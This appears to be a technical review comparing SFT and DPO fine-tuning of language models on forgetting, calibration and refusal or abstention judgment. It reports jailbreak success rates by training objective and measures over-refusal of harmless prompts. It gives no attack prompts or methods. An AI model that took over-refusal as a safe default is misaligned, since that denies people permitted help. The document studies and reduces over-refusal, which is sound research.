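The evidence for a sharp difference between objectives is weaker outside mathematics. The table gives the success rate of the jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all training budgets.

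| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Outside mathematics, every difference is within the margins of error of nearly two percentage points either way. In mathematics, the KL penalty has the highest average, although Vennemeyer and colleagues count it among the objectives that limit vulnerability. Averaging over budgets could hide differences that appear only in the longest runs, but their size depends on the task.

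DPO has no advantage over SFT in these results, unlike in those of Thede and colleagues. Both findings can be right, because resistance to jailbreaks is only one of many abilities. The training data also differed slightly between objectives, since DPO and ORPO had unsafe answers added as rejected examples. The formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues print for DPO has no reference model, so if their code followed it, they tested something closer to SimPO than to ordinary DPO.

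SFT seems to be the better choice for learning a new task from very little data. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) divided a fixed amount of training data between SFT and preference training on four tasks, starting from models that had only been pretrained. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, combining the two worked better, often with a larger share of preference data as the budget grew. Skipping SFT gave poor results on tasks such as mathematics. The study measured performance on the new tasks, so it doesn't show which method causes less forgetting in a finished chat model. It helps explain why matched comparisons of the two methods are scarce, since developers have good reason to run DPO after SFT and seldom run it in place of SFT.

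That order complicates the results of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), which compared SFT with several preference methods on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. On instructions like those in the training data, all the methods gave similarly factual answers. On less familiar material, DPO and KTO did best and SFT did worst. But every preference-trained model began as a copy of the SFT model and then received further training on general instructions and safety. As in the work of Ganguly and colleagues, part of the advantage could come from the additional training, and this study had no run with more SFT to test that.

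Janiak and colleagues also found that ORPO's safety fell sharply on unfamiliar data, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found ORPO the most resistant to jailbreaks in their longer mathematics runs. Combining an SFT term with a preference term therefore doesn't have a predictable effect on safety, even if the SFT term keeps the chosen answer from losing probability.

The table below compares the studies by size, data and how evenly they treated SFT and DPO.

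| Study | Model sizes | Training data | Matched comparison? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thede and colleagues | 4B to 80B | 60,000 SFT examples and 126,000 pairs in the main runs | Yes, in a separate test, but with different answers | 12.66% forgetting under SFT, 2.71% under DPO; no consistent effect of size |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1B to 7.1B | Five writing tasks in turn | No DPO | Forgetting grew with size, but scores ended near guessing |
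| Ganguly and colleagues | 4B, 9B, 27B | About 14,300 worked attempts | Only at 4B, against more SFT | Better retention after DPO at every size; a tie with more SFT on reliability at 4B |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8B, 30B | 74,865 SFT examples, then 12,204 or 14,679 pairs | No, DPO followed SFT | DPO regained 10.19 of 20.52 points at 8B and 2.27 of 12.46 at 30B |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | 2B to 9B | 25,000 to 800,000 tokens | Mostly, but DPO also saw unsafe answers | SFT and DPO about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks |
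| *Balancing the Budget* | Several | Fixed budgets, some under 1,000 examples | Yes, by budget | SFT alone best on new tasks below 1,000 examples |
| Janiak and colleagues | 7B | About 20,500 examples after SFT | No, DPO followed SFT | DPO and KTO more factual than SFT on unfamiliar material |

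## Which method leaves a model's confidence better matched to its accuracy?

DPO often preserves more of a model's other abilities than SFT does, but SFT can leave the model better calibrated. SFT can bring a model's confidence close to its accuracy if the training labels are typical of the questions it will face, while DPO tends to push confidence towards certainty. SFT can also make a model overconfident when it makes many passes over a small dataset.

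### Why the SFT loss rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions. It always gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7, but only 60% of those answers are right. Its average SFT loss is then 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, and raising it to 0.9 would increase the loss to 0.984. The loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

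*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment such as "wherever confidence is 0.7, make it 0.6" would lower its cross-entropy loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches this point. The researchers assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and argue that adjusting confidence is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

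To test calibration, researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. When the same models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled answers were different.

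Many chat models were overconfident. To see which stage of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result fits what the DPO loss rewards.

### Why the DPO loss pushes towards certainty

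Consider a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, where "Yes" is the right answer to a share p of them and "No" is right for the rest. SFT on the right answers has its lowest loss when the model says "Yes" with probability p. For DPO, each question supplies a pair with the right answer chosen and the wrong one rejected. Because these pairs conflict, the loss has a finite optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

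Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of "Yes" under the trained model and the reference model. Dividing the labels' log-odds by β exaggerates the evidence in the labels, multiplying the log-odds by ten at β = 0.1. The table shows the optimal π when π_ref is 50%.

| Share of questions where "Yes" is right | SFT | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
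| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

A real run may stop before it reaches these values, but DPO pushes the model towards certainty whenever β is below 1. In this simple case, it still ranks the questions correctly, because a higher p gives a higher π. DPO would therefore worsen ECE but not AUROC, and temperature scaling could correct the miscalibration.

### Qwen3-4B after SFT, GRPO and DPO

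Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same seven tasks, using 5,000 examples per task. Four were classification tasks, where they used the probability of the model's chosen label as its confidence. The other three were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) with and without retrieved documents. For these, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct, and included examples of this self-evaluation in the training data.

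| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did best on every measure. GRPO and DPO also improved ECE, but much less than SFT did. GRPO barely changed AUROC, and DPO lowered it slightly. These averages support a weaker claim than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

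With DPO, ECE fell by slightly less than accuracy rose on all four classification tasks, as we would expect from a model that stayed almost certain and was right more often. The improvement in ECE therefore doesn't mean that the model had learned to express doubt. When Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, into ten groups by confidence, nine groups had an average confidence of 1.000 after DPO, although their accuracy ranged from 76% to 96%. After SFT, by contrast, the group with an average confidence of 0.76 was right 75% of the time.

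On trivia without documents, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.255 to 0.172 after DPO, even though accuracy fell by almost a point. Before training, confidence was 0.23 on a group of answers that was 24% correct and 0.98 on a group that was 34% correct. After DPO, it was 0.29 on a group that was 42% correct and 1.00 on a group that was 62% correct. The jump after DPO closely matches the formula above, which predicts a steep jump at 50% accuracy when β is small. Xie and colleagues used a β of 0.05.

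DPO's lower AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Across the other six tasks, the average was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after, so DPO didn't generally make the model worse at ranking its answers. SFT still did better on those six tasks, raising the average to 0.876.

These results are hard to apply to DPO in general because every rejected answer on GSM8K and TriviaQA was an empty string. Such pairs train the model to say something rather than nothing, and they contain no plausible mistake for DPO to make less likely. Developers normally use very different pairs. The self-evaluation examples did contrast right and wrong judgments, so the empty strings aren't an obvious cause of the poor AUROC on GSM8K. DPO also ran at half of SFT's learning rate and processed 16 pairs per step, compared with 32 examples for SFT.

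SFT had favourable data, because for mathematics and trivia Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers. On GSM8K, training on the model's own solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.62%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.09%. They report only accuracy for this comparison, so we don't know whether the original solutions also harmed calibration. The self-evaluation examples mattered too, since they trained the model directly on the judgment that the test measured. A developer who fine-tunes on ordinary answers alone would probably not see the same improvement.

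Xie and colleagues also tested whether the improvement was useful in practice by letting models look up documents for a trivia question whenever their confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the SFT model's lookups from 1.6% of questions to 83.5%, but the original model's only from 25.0% to 30.6%. A developer could therefore control how often the SFT model looked up documents much more precisely. At similar lookup rates, however, the SFT model had only a small advantage in accuracy. It gained 8.3 points by looking up documents for 19.4% of questions, and the original gained 7.9 points with 21.5%.

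### Small datasets and repeated passes

The argument for SFT applies to questions like those in the training data, as long as the model hasn't memorized them. Once it has, it gets every training question right, and raising its confidence further still lowers the loss. The model can then become more confident on new questions too, even if its accuracy on them has stopped improving.

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions it could already answer. Accuracy on the test questions levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. By the end, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When they trained on questions the model couldn't answer, confidence and accuracy rose together. At step 600, AUROC was 0.85 for this model and 0.77 for the one trained on familiar questions.

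The results on confidence conflict with those on forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts damage a model's existing knowledge, while Wang and colleagues found that familiar ones inflate its confidence. Removing a quarter of the familiar examples improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another, so it isn't a dependable solution.

Wang and colleagues also report results for five ordinary datasets of different sizes. I added the error rate to the table because a model that is completely certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate.

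| Dataset | Training examples | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9% | 9.5% |

ECE falls as the datasets grow, mostly because the models are right more often. The extra data may have improved their accuracy, or the larger datasets may have been easier. In most rows ECE is close to the error rate, so the models were still almost certain of nearly every answer. The two WinoGrande sets show the same pattern, and they are the fairest comparison because they share a task and a test set.

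The best remedy in this study was to discourage high confidence only on examples that the model already knew. On the small WinoGrande set, this reduced ECE to between 7.0% and 9.4%, depending on the version, and slightly improved accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 15.4%. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead randomly switch off parts of LoRA's added weights during training, because unneeded capacity makes it easier to overfit a small dataset.

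Other evidence on dataset size is less clear. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and tests how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones. SFT significantly improved this ranking in 47 combinations and significantly worsened it in 43. Varying the number of examples from 100 to 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 combinations, but in only 13 when the number of training steps was held constant. Some of the apparent effect of dataset size may therefore come from longer training.

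The near-even split between better and worse results may be misleading. Two of the measures, average token probability and average token entropy, changed by almost exactly opposite amounts, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on one task. High entropy means low confidence, so we would see this pattern if the researchers had forgotten to reverse the sign of entropy, and some improvements would then be counted as losses. On average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

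Another result in the study doesn't depend on that sign. Between the first pass and the end of training, Llama 3.1-8B became more confident but less accurate on 51% of its answers to reading questions. The reverse happened on only 12%. So SFT can improve the ranking of answers overall and still make the model more confident in many answers that got worse.

More data doesn't steadily improve calibration in smaller models either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a classifier's expected calibration error was 9.6% with a tenth of the training data and 4.1% with a fifth. With all the data, its confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy.

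Unrepresentative labels can cause miscalibration even without memorization, as in the invented set of 200 corrections, where every user is wrong. Shifts in subject matter also worsen calibration. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the Llama3-8B model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.2% on similar questions and 23.4% on psychology questions.

### Restoring calibration with another round of SFT

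Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence after DPO to preference collapse, in which a model favours the chosen answer more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option even when that option is wrong.

Researchers fine-tuned several finished chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions for five passes, training only on the letter of the correct answer. The table shows results for the three DPO models they name, tested on new questions from the same sources.

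| Model | ECE after DPO | With temperature scaling | After further SFT | Accuracy before and after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error, so a large part of the damage was uniform overconfidence, as the formula for DPO suggests. Further SFT did better and also raised accuracy. Its improvement carried over to ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data, although temperature scaling did equally well there for the Llama model. Win rates in chat-quality tests changed little.

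The learning rate may partly explain why 3,000 examples improved calibration here, when similar numbers left the models in the study by Wang and colleagues with almost complete confidence in every answer. Xiao and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, as did Xie and colleagues for SFT, and a low rate makes memorization less likely. The two studies also used different starting models, so we can't tell from them alone why their results differ.

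Xiao and colleagues distinguish two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model could reach with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. By definition, a model below this limit is in the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it is in the non-calibratable regime and must retain some calibration error. If the limit were 60%, for example, a model with 70% accuracy could not reach an ECE of zero. Nobody knows where the limit lies for a real model, so developers can't use the theory to predict which regime applies.

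To illustrate the non-calibratable regime, they also trained the models to predict the question text and added a penalty for calibration error. Accuracy rose to 83–85%, but ECE was 0.09 to 0.10, worse than with the simpler SFT. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about the same under both methods, so most of the gain was specific to the training sources. A model trained with only the penalty moved towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

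### Averaging the weights before and after post-training

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, restore some calibration without any further training. They combine the weights of the pretrained model with those of the finished chat model. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{pretrained}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{chat}}.$$

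Setting λ = 0 gives the pretrained model, and λ = 1 gives the chat model. The main results come from following an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight line gave similar results. The table shows Gemma-3-12B's results on MMLU-Pro and its scores for following instructions and avoiding toxic language.

| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Follows instructions | Toxicity test (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
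| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.5, the merged model was more accurate than both the pretrained model and the chat model, and its ECE was half that of the chat model. The gain in accuracy over the chat model was larger for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models than for smaller ones. But merging has a severe drawback for a model that has to refuse or follow instructions. Moving a tenth of the way back towards the pretrained model lowered the safety score from 86.4 to 58.2. Hu and colleagues point out that the merged models are no less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download, but that doesn't help a developer who needs the chat model's safeguards.

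Their results don't show whether SFT or preference training caused the original overconfidence, because the chat models had gone through a full post-training sequence. But in all seven models tested on MMLU-Pro, ECE rose from at most 0.07 before post-training to at least 0.33 after it. Developers seldom report such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the documentation for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

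### Confidence stated in words

Most users never see a model's probabilities, so they rely on the confidence expressed in its answers. Training a model to imitate people is a poor way to make that expressed confidence accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that models express too much confidence, possibly because they copy how people talk. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that chat models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one supplied by a user.

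SFT can work well if the labels come from the model's own performance. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) has a model answer each question several times and uses the share of correct answers as its confidence label. A model that answers a question correctly six times out of ten learns to state 60%. Labelling this way avoids the usual problem of a single label that implies certainty. Only the stated confidence counts towards the loss, so training doesn't directly change the answer or the reasoning.

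*ConfTuner* (2025) avoids the need for such labels by training stated confidence with a version of the Brier score. If a model is right 60% of the time, stating 60% gives an average squared error of 0.24 and stating 90% gives 0.33, so the error is lowest when stated confidence matches accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training stated confidence cut the rate of highly confident errors more than tenfold without reducing the accuracy of the model's reasoning. Most of the remaining errors came with low stated confidence.

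Reward-based training can also improve stated confidence if the reward depends on that confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several reinforcement learning methods that add a Brier-style term to the reward for correct answers. It recommends SFT beforehand so that the model starts with a reasonable spread of confidence levels. Preference pairs can improve stated confidence too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, describes LACIE, which builds DPO pairs according to whether an answer was correct, how certain it sounded and whether a listener model accepted it.

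The better method therefore depends on whether a developer needs a graded figure or a simple signal. SFT has the stronger case for answer probabilities and stated percentages, provided that the labels cover both successes and failures and the model doesn't memorize them. DPO's pull towards certainty is a clear disadvantage for those uses, but it could be an advantage when the model only has to choose between "I'm sure" and "I'm not sure". Suppose the training data pair "I'm sure" with right answers and "I'm not sure" with wrong ones. On questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, the SFT loss is lowest when it says "I'm sure" at random in 60% of its replies. DPO with a β of 0.1 and a reference model that uses both phrases equally often would make it say "I'm sure" in 98% of its replies to those questions, and in 2% of its replies to questions it gets right 40% of the time. The user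 would then get a consistent signal of whether the answer is more likely right than wrong.

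## Which method keeps the judgment of when to refuse or abstain?

Neither method reliably keeps this judgment. DPO has reduced needless refusals in some models but failed to produce needed ones in others, and in one classifier it replaced missed cases with false alarms. The clearest improvement came from a study that used DPO on pairs favouring refusal in some cases and answering in others, but it had no SFT model for comparison. Several of the studies also measure either needless refusals or missed ones badly or not at all, which makes it hard to tell whether training changed how well a model recognises when to refuse or only how readily it refuses.

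### Fewer false refusals in Hausa

SFT on refusals alone tends to cause over-refusal, and it did so in Hausa, a West African language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Hausa translations of an English safety dataset. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, and the other 7,000 were unedited machine output. All the training prompts came from categories of harm such as violence and crime. The researchers ran SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and tested each model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

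| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT on 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The DPO models' scores may not reflect better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. False refusals fell and the models were still scored as refusing every harmful request, but the untrained model scored just as well and could barely write Hausa. The judge model marked replies to harmful prompts as safe unless they contained something harmful, so gibberish counted as a refusal. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model and both DPO models rambled about the shop without refusing. Asked what *dahu* is (a food made from millet),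 all three replied in Chinese.

DPO therefore seems to have undone much of what SFT had taught, including both fluency and over-refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the poor language to the DPO loss, which compares answers without rewarding good Hausa. That could explain a decline, but not why the replies became so similar to those of the untrained model. The preference pairs don't explain the fall in false refusals either. They contained no harmless prompts, so they should have made over-refusal worse, as one-sided data usually does. The DPO stage may have started from the wrong weights, and the published results can't rule this out.

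The figure of 11% is also doubtful. The judge classed replies to harmless prompts as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and the helpfulness score counts a partly helpful reply as half. If the models had refused only 11% of these prompts, they would have scored at least 0.445. They scored 0.255 and 0.235, so the judge must have classed at least about half of the replies as refusals. SFT on 10,000 examples scored 0.260, so DPO had no advantage over it on this measure.

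### Questions that an image can't answer

Declining can also be the right response to a harmless question, such as one about a detail that a photograph doesn't show. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, 2026) used four methods to train three models that read images and text on 10,000 examples. They then asked 900 questions that the images couldn't answer, so the ideal refusal rate was 100%. The figures in brackets show how many replies mixed refusal language with an attempt to answer.

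| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (1.6%) | 34.7% (2.4%) |
| SFT | 87.7% (27.9%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (2.1%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (1.7%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

SFT and ORPO missed the fewest unanswerable questions, but many of their refusals also included an answer. DPO produced few of these mixed replies in the InternVL models and many in Qwen, so they seem to accompany a large rise in refusals under any method. The starting rates don't explain why DPO changed Qwen a lot but barely changed InternVL3-8B.

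In the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, prompting alone had about as large an effect as DPO. When Suresh and colleagues told the untrained model to refuse if the image lacked evidence, it refused 40.9% of the questions, almost exactly the rate DPO reached without the instruction.

To check for false refusals, the researchers asked every trained model to explain what was in each of the 176 test images, and no model ever refused. Scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, didn't change detectably. So the models hadn't learned to refuse everything. But a request to describe a picture is easy to distinguish from a question about a missing detail. A harder control would ask about a visible detail, such as the colour of a coat, in the same form as the unanswerable questions. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, models still answered ordinary instructions while refusing harmless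 prompts that sounded harmful. The rise in refusals here could likewise come from a lower threshold for refusing any specific question about an image, and the controls wouldn't reveal it.

### Three failed attempts with DPO

Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. After general SFT on 291,223 examples, its second generation refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to raise the refusal rate with DPO, two on the first generation and one on the second.

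One attempt used preference pairs extracted from an existing dataset, and another used about 28,400 third-party pairs. Neither made the model safer. The most informative attempt used the model's own harmful replies as rejected answers and good refusals as chosen ones. By the end of training, the model ranked nearly every pair correctly according to the training metrics, but when it wrote replies to 16 new harmful requests, it refused none of them.

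Menezes and colleagues explain that the metrics compare two fixed answers, while behaviour depends on what the model writes freely, starting with the first token. The metrics can therefore improve greatly while refusals remain rare. DPO training software usually reports log-ratios multiplied by β, which was 0.1 here. If so, the reported value of 0.85 for the chosen answers means that their log-probability rose by 8.5, which made the refusals about 5,000 times as likely as before. A refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only about five in a million. The near-perfect accuracy means that nearly all pairs had a positive margin, but a pair can have a positive margin while the harmful reply remains far more likely than the refusal.

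This attempt may have changed the model too little. It ran for only 153 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and at the reported margin of 1.03, DPO was still giving the average pair about half the weight it had at the start of training. DPO margins have no maximum, although Menezes and colleagues describe a margin of 1.0 as perfect. The result is a strong reason to distrust the training metrics, but a weaker reason to reject DPO.

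After SFT on a final training set of 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples, the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 3.2. We have no false-refusal rate for the model before this stage, so we can't tell how much of its ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones was new.

The model's refusals depended heavily on the mix of training examples. In an earlier version, general examples made up 11% of the data, and the model refused half of the 34 harmless prompts used during development. In a controlled series of runs, raising the share of general data from 10% to 50% cut false refusals from 32.4% to 5.9%, but correct refusals also fell, from all 16 harmful prompts to 14. This pattern is consistent with a shift in the model's threshold for refusing, although 16 prompts are too few to be sure.

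A more targeted change seems to have improved the model's judgment of when to refuse. Menezes and colleagues found the model refusing people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so they raised the number of helpful examples from 145 to 280 and repeated those about crises. False refusals fell from 8 to 4 of the 34 harmless prompts, while correct refusals rose from 14 to 15 of 16. The samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with the argument that opposite cases help most when they resemble the ones the model gets wrong.

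### A test that measures what DPO trains

DPO easily beat SFT in a closely matched comparison that included abstention, but the test favoured DPO. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral-8B to judge answers based on retrieved documents. Abstaining was the better answer when the documents lacked the necessary evidence. Both methods used the same 2,540 pairs and learning rate, but SFT saw only the chosen answers. The score was the share of new pairs in which the model assigned a higher log-probability to the better answer.

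| Test | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (373 pairs) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal questions (156 pairs) | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

The test checks the sign of the gap that DPO widens, whereas SFT may raise the log-probability of the rejected answer along with that of the chosen one when the two are similar. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as the likely reason for DPO's advantage. Such a score suits a reward model, which ranks answers, but it doesn't show which model would abstain more wisely when writing its own replies, and the researchers didn't test that. Their score is stricter than Manacá's training accuracy because it uses new pairs and the model's actual probabilities, but Manacá is an example of how badly a ranking of fixed answers can predict behaviour.

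Within these limits, DPO made the model better at judging when to abstain. When the documents in the general test contained the answer, the share of pairs in which the model preferred to abstain fell from 25.6% to 7.0%. When the documents lacked the answer, the share in which it preferred to answer fell from 70% to 22%. Together these changes raise discrimination (d′) from about 0.1 to 2.2, although each rate is based on only about 50 pairs. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for SFT.

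The higher score on legal questions is weaker evidence about abstention. In the original legal pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and their paired answers about 100. A sum of log-probabilities favours short text, so the researchers had a model rewrite the short replies to be longer. On questions that the documents could answer, the rewriting replaced the rejected abstentions with invented answers. These pairs no longer test whether a model abstains needlessly, so a model could score 91.7% and still do so often.

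### When DPO goes too far

A threshold that has moved too far is easier to see in a classifier, where every case has a known label. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to decide whether social media posts were polarized, for example by vilifying or dehumanizing a group. After SFT on 3,222 posts, each with a short written rationale, the model missed many polarized posts, so the researchers applied DPO and tested the results on 533 polarized posts and 919 others.

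| Training | Missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 158 (29.6%) | 137 (14.9%) | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| SFT, then DPO on 330 pairs | 132 (24.8%) | 155 (16.9%) | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| SFT, then DPO on 721 pairs | 64 (12.0%) | 274 (29.8%) | 1.70 | −0.32 |

DPO mostly shifted the model's threshold, making it more likely to call any post polarized. The rise in d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes polarized posts from others, is small enough to be due to chance. Total errors fell from 295 to 287 with 330 preference pairs but rose to 338 with 721.

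Whether 721 pairs were too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Gupta and colleagues argue that a missed post does more harm than a false alarm, which a moderator can reverse. The 721-pair set led to 68 fewer misses and 119 more false alarms than the 330-pair set, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a false alarm. The two sets also differed in quality, because the researchers made the smaller one by removing duplicates from the 721 pairs and filtering them by length.

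To discourage misses, the researchers ranked sampled answers with correct ones first, false alarms next and misses last. But this ranking can't have caused the shift. Each post has only one right label, so its sampled answers can't include both a false alarm and a miss, and the two are never compared. The balance of mistakes across the whole set of pairs is a more likely cause.

A later experiment with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, supports this explanation. Of its 299 pairs, 62% corrected false alarms and 38% corrected misses, and this time the threshold moved the other way. The reported precision and recall imply that false alarms fell from about 172 to 155 and misses rose from about 92 to 102, while d′ stayed at 1.8. An AI judge had also filtered these pairs, so their balance wasn't the only difference from the first experiment.

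Repeated training on the same pairs can do even more damage than training on a large set of pairs. Mistral-Nemo's macro-F1 was 0.801 after two passes over 260 earlier pairs and 0.651 after ten. Macro-F1 averages a combined measure of precision and recall over both labels.

### Pairs that favour refusing and answering

In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) used preference pairs well suited to preventing this drift. They used each of 1,918 questions about Australian law twice, once with the right document in the prompt and once with an unrelated one. With the right document, the chosen reply was the correct answer and the rejected reply was a fixed sentence saying that the context was insufficient. With the unrelated document, they swapped the two replies. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama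 3.2 model on these pairs and tested it on 150 other questions, again with both kinds of document.

| | Refused with the right document | Refused with an unrelated document | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 53.2% | 87.3% | 1.1 |
| After DPO | 1.5% | 99.3% | 4.6 |

Both kinds of error fell, so discrimination improved. A threshold shift can't explain this, because it would lower one kind of error and raise the other. The exact d′ after training is uncertain because both rates are so close to their limits.

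As in the invented corrections example, two-sided data rule out learning to respond the same way every time. If training raised the log-odds of refusing by 20 regardless of the document's contents, the average DPO loss on these mirrored pairs would rise from 0.69 to 1.13 at a β of 0.1.

However, the over-refusal that DPO corrected came from the model overreacting to its prompt, not from a small imitation dataset. The prompt included an instruction to refuse if the context was insufficient. When Maniyar and colleagues removed it, the model answered almost every question that came with the right document.

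The unrelated documents were also easy to recognize, because the researchers picked them at random. Franzone and colleagues tested four larger models, which correctly abstained 95% of the time when given random passages but only 74% to 77% of the time when three common search methods chose passages related to the question. A legal search tool would usually return related passages, so the 99.3% refusal rate is probably too optimistic for real use.

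Maniyar and colleagues also didn't try SFT on the same prompts, so their results don't show that the preference loss was necessary. None of these studies trained models with SFT and with DPO on the same mix of prompts to answer and prompts to decline, then counted both needless refusals and failures to decline in the models' own replies to hard prompts of both types.

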